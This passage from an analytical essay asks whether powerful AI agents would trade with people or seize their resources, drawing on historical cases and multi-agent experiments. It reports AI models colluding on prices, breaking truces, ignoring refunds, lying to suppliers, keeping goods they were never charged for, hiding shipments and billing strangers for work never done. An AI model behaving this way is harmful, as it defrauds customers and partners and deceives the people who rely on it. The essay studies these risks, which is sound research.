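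Fur traders depended on Native American hunters, but settlers who wanted farms could use the land without its owners. An agent that needs no human labour is in the settlers' position. The decades of land purchases suggest that even such an agent may pay while fighting takes a lot of resources, but they give no reason to expect it to keep paying once fighting takes few. The peace in Jha's ports is weaker evidence about such an agent, because it began with a service that the stronger group couldn't provide for itself.

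Copying weakens the same protection. Medieval merchants couldn't acquire a rival's trading network by watching it, but an AI that learns a person's job can pass the skill to every copy of itself. Copying also changes who bears the losses from fighting. A settler in a militia risked his life and farm, whereas an AI with backups and reusable attack programs already has something like a standing army. The Acadian case suggests making the AI or its owner, whichever would profit from an attack, pay for the damage, though this could work only while someone was strong enough to enforce payment.

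Speed matters partly because institutions take time to develop. The settler population took 90 years to grow from under 3 million to 38 million, and even that was fast enough to make treaties obsolete soon after both sides signed them. Laboratory players had repeated chances to discover that exchange was better than theft. Software agents could play thousands of rounds in a day, so AIs of similar strength might quickly settle on rules of exchange among themselves. People couldn't learn at that pace, and a single decisive seizure would leave no further rounds to learn from.

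The finding about alternative trading partners should carry over to AI more easily, because it depends on what an agent would lose, not on whether the agent is human. An AI with many suppliers, or with factories of its own, risks little by attacking one group of people. The number of buyers also matters. When France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763, Native American nations there lost a rival to Britain that they could turn to, and the British Crown declared itself the only lawful buyer of their land. People selling to several competing AIs would have a better chance of being paid than people selling to one, unless the AIs agreed on which of them could buy.

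## Evidence from artificial agents

Researchers can place artificial agents in a world of scarce resources and observe whether they share, trade or steal. Such an experiment tests the choice between trade and seizure only if the agents can do both. The result also depends on whether anyone punishes theft, whether the agents expect to meet again, and what their designers trained or told them to do.

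### Apples, beams and barter

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to favor actions that bring more reward. In the paper, two such agents moved around a small grid and collected apples, which grew back after a delay. Each could also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice was out of the game for a while. Firing earned nothing directly and took time away from gathering.

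The agents learned to gather side by side when apples grew back quickly, but when apples were scarce they learned to fire often, because the shooter could collect the apples its rival missed. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more, since a hit brought no reward except the apples collected afterwards. Patience also favoured conflict in McBride and Skaperdas's split-or-flip game, where victory brought lasting gains.

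Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive in the apple game. But in a second game, where two wolves got more reward by hunting together, larger networks made the agents cooperate more. Greater ability helped the agents learn whichever complicated strategy was rewarded, and the environment determined whether that strategy was violent.

The apple gatherers and the agents in Harris and Suo's maze had nothing to exchange. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Michael Johanson and colleagues studied agents that could trade. These agents collected apples and bananas, and differed in which fruit they were good at producing and which they preferred to eat. They learned to barter, and prices came to reflect how plentiful each fruit was nearby. Some agents then learned to profit by buying fruit where its price was low and carrying it to places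 where its price was high.

The researchers had to build in much of what made trade possible. An agent could offer one apple for two bananas, for example, and the environment made the swap automatically when a nearby agent's offer matched. No agent could take another's fruit, or receive fruit without giving its own in return. Changes to the rewards, the bartering actions or the agents' design could also help or hinder trade. The experiment shows that simple learners can discover prices when property is completely secure, but not whether they would still barter if they could steal.

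### A town where robbery is free

Before such experiments begin, language models have already learned about trade and theft from human writing, and their makers have usually trained them to be helpful. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), by Gordon Dai and colleagues, was an early test of how they behave without a government. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes its setting as a resource-driven world inspired by Hobbes's political theory. The agents fought at first, then accepted a sovereign and settled into peaceful cooperation.

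In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a town of 25 residents, each controlled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Every resident starts with 7 to 9 units of cash and needs about one unit a day to stay alive. Residents earn wages in three factories, where workers share the output equally. They can also give cash away, propose a merger between factories, attack one another, or pay to raise a new resident and receive part of its future wages.

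A successful attacker removes the victim and takes all its cash. The chance of success depends on the difference between the attacker's cash and the victim's, following Hirshleifer's difference form with cash in place of arms and k equal to 1. Against a victim with 8 units, an attacker with 6 units succeeds about 12% of the time, one with 8 succeeds 50% of the time, and one with 10 succeeds about 88% of the time.

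| Attacker's cash | Chance of success | Average gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 88% | 7.0 |
| 16 | More than 99.9% | 8.0 |

A failed attack has no effect, so F equals T in the break-even formula and the break-even probability is zero. An agent that cared only about its immediate cash would attack at any odds. After beating one equal, it would hold about 16 units and would almost certainly beat each remaining resident who held 8.

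The factories give residents another reason to attack, because under the published settings each worker's wage falls whenever someone else joins the same factory. If the three factories were equal and the 25 residents spread out evenly, each resident would earn about 0.67 units a day, less than it needs. Killing a colleague would therefore bring a one-time gain and also raise the survivors' wages.

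The victims have little to trade because cash is the only good. Swapping cash for cash creates value only if one side is close to starving and can repay later. A resident who raises another has a small encompassing interest in keeping it alive, because it receives part of the other's wages. But nobody enforces agreements or punishes robbery. Residents meet every day with no announced end, but they remember only three days, and a dead victim can't retaliate.

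Given these incentives, the residents were surprisingly peaceful when the researchers gave them no particular values. GPT-5, another OpenAI model, labelled the behaviour in the logs, and by a measure based on those labels, residents cooperated about nine times for every betrayal. This measure somewhat overstates how peaceful they were, because it counts planning a joint attack as cooperation and doesn't count attacking someone who was never an ally as a betrayal.

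Zhang and colleagues then added a few sentences to the residents' prompts telling them to embrace or reject a value. When the whole town valued power, the ratio fell from about nine to one to about seven to three. When it valued tradition, betrayal almost disappeared. When it rejected benevolence (care for the people one deals with), the population quickly collapsed. In one such town, a resident gave another a gift to strengthen their alliance, but later sent the message "Sorry, it's just business" when attacking the recipient.

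The researchers also estimated two population levels at which a town stops growing or shrinking. A town tends to return to the upper level after small losses, but below the lower level it keeps shrinking, so a narrower gap between the levels leaves it less able to survive losses. The gap was 19.0 residents without added values and 5.4 when half the residents rejected benevolence. When half rejected power, betrayal fell, but the gap also narrowed, to 11.2, because those residents put so much weight on equality that they had little interest in expanding the town.

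The rewards for attacking were the same in every version, so the prompts must account for most of the difference. We therefore learn less about what the model would do by itself. The researchers say they avoided role-play, but they instructed each resident to stay in character and, in the prompt for power, to seek dominance, so the model may have been following directions rather than pursuing cash.

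The peaceful towns without added values are more informative, because most dealings there were cooperative even though the instructions described robbery and its rewards. But the instructions didn't mention that a failed attack carried no penalty, so some residents may have held back because they feared losing. GPT-4o may also have failed to work out how profitable repeated attacks would be. Tests with a Mistral model gave a similar pattern across values, though neither model is close to the best available in late 2026.

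### Price floors and broken truces

Stronger models have competed in a business simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The company's *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a vending machine to run for one simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. They can gain at others' expense through fraud and broken promises, but the competition doesn't involve force.

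BusinessDay reports that Andon told Claude Opus 4.6, made by Anthropic, to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold stock at a markup to rivals that had run out. Those sales were still trade, because the rivals chose to pay the markup rather than leave their machines empty.

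The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a later contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each knew that the others were AI models but not which ones. All paid $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched that price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus. The management answered every complaint with a noncommittal message and never intervened.

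The deal was so weak because undercutting it brought a large immediate gain and only a small later loss. Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day in total and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each seller makes a profit of $6.50 a day. A seller that cuts its price by a cent makes $19.20 on the first day, a gain of $12.70. If the others then match the cut, each seller makes $6.40 a day, ten cents less than before, so the losses take 127 days to cancel the gain.

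If the others cut their price to $1.50 instead, the cheat would lose its gain within two days, but they would also give up their own profit. The models had months of further competition ahead, which according to the folk theorem could have sustained the deal, but matching the cheat's price was too mild a punishment. The simulated year also had a fixed end, after which no one could retaliate.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

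Opus 5 treated customers in much the same way. It paid only $8.54 in refunds over six games, and in one game it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a game, so refusing refunds saved very little, even without enforcement.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had suggested price-fixing or gone along with it in all six of its Arena games. The newer Opus 5.5 considered colluding roughly thirty times and decided against it each time. The objective was still to make money, which suggests that changes in training mattered. But Opus 5.5 also faced different opponents and played only four games, so training may not explain the whole difference.

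Opus 5.5 showed restraint towards rivals but still lied to suppliers. In one solo run, it was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. This is the bluffing problem in Fearon's account of bargaining, although here no deal was lost. Andon counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately, so the lies it counts aren't just memory errors.

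Some behaviour came closer to seizure. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Neither model used force, but each kept something that its owner hadn't agreed to give away. A supplier that noticed could have demanded payment or stopped selling to the model.

A model can do very well in this environment without lying. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon says never lied, made the most money of any model in the solo version, with an average balance of $15,515. Opus 5.5 lied and made $9,235. Astra may simply be more capable, so the comparison doesn't show that honesty increases profit.

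Cartels also form in other simulated markets. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews experiments with Cournot markets, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the total determines the price. Language-model agents learned to hold back output and divide markets among themselves. The review cites Syrnikov and colleagues, who found that only strict enforcement by an institution curbed the collusion. This fits the Arena, where the management's empty replies gave the models no reason to change their behavior.

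Behavior in a cartel is poor evidence of whether agents respect property, though. Cartel members cooperate to take more from customers, so a model that kept every promise to its cartel could still harm everyone outside it. Breaking a price-fixing deal can help customers, as Sol's one-cent price cut did. For people, it matters whether AIs keep their agreements with people as well as with each other.

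### Invoices for strangers

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) tested behaviour outside a simulation. The company gave seven models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and let them run for 72 hours. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that service providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done.

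Qwen sent the invoices to try to get money without giving anything in return. Sending another invoice took almost no resources, and Qwen had no continuing relationship with the recipients. As in the simulated town, failure left the agent almost no worse off, so even a tiny chance of payment could make an attempt worthwhile. Service providers had already penalised Qwen by blocking its emails, but it responded by switching to invoices. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once.

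None of the seven models earned any revenue, and together they spent nearly $3,200. Most also chose to sleep for most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours without a break, which a persistent resource-seeking agent wouldn't do. The instruction to make money led to some reckless behaviour, but it didn't make every model a determined profit-maximiser.

Models also deceive each other when nobody asks them to. *Do Language Models Deceive?* placed models in art auctions and found deception in 44 percent of competitive interactions. The models labelled the tactics, which included pretending not to want a painting. Human bidders do this too, and it affects the price without seizing anything from the owner. The figure is therefore better evidence that models bluff than that they would steal.

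The pattern in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, is harder to explain by incentives. The researchers put agents running on GPT-5.4 into a resource-gathering simulation, with no mention of deception or strategy in the prompts. Among agents whose goals were fully aligned, 28.65 percent of messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65 percent among competing agents and 19.31 percent in mixed groups.

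The competing agents did not deceive most, although we would expect them to if deception were mainly a way to win resources from rivals. The results suggest that models may mislead partners out of habit, or for reasons that have little to do with resources. This makes it risky to infer an agent's goals from its honesty. It also makes trade harder, since a seller who can't rely on a friendly partner's messages needs another way to check them.

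### Testing strength and dependence together

These experiments leave the choice between buying and seizing mostly untested. Johanson and colleagues' agents could trade but not steal. Zhang and colleagues' residents could rob each other but had only one kind of good. The Arena models could buy and cheat, but they competed over a simulated bank balance rather than resources that would let them escape all future punishment.

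None of these studies systematically raises one agent's chance of winning from low to nearly certain while keeping everything else the same. The simulated town comes closest, because a single successful robbery can make a resident almost unbeatable. But its designers compared towns with different values, not weak and strong residents within a town. They also didn't make the victims' work valuable to the strongest resident, so the simulation can't show whether depending on others would restrain that resident.

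Researchers have begun to build longer and more varied tests. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) combines auctions, bluffing and bargaining in a game of 50 to 60 turns, and *The Energy Society* (2026) studies whether agents cooperate when their survival is at stake. But *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) finds that existing simulations focus mainly on short-term coordination or exchange between two agents, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (November 2026) describes economic simulations as small and tightly restricted.

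A more direct test could have an agent choose repeatedly between buying and seizing while researchers raised the odds that seizing would succeed. With the payoffs from the first break-even example, an agent with linear utility would start seizing once those odds passed 40 percent.

An agent that kept buying at 90 percent would be following its training or its instructions rather than the payoffs. Researchers could then change the prompt but keep the payoffs the same, to see how easily the agent starts seizing. They could also let the other agents produce something that the strong one can't make. If the strong agent stopped seizing when its victims' future work became valuable, and started again once it could replace them, that would be evidence that dependence had restrained it. The designers would still control the stakes in these tests, and a model that treats robbery as a move in a game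 might act differently when it could take real resources.
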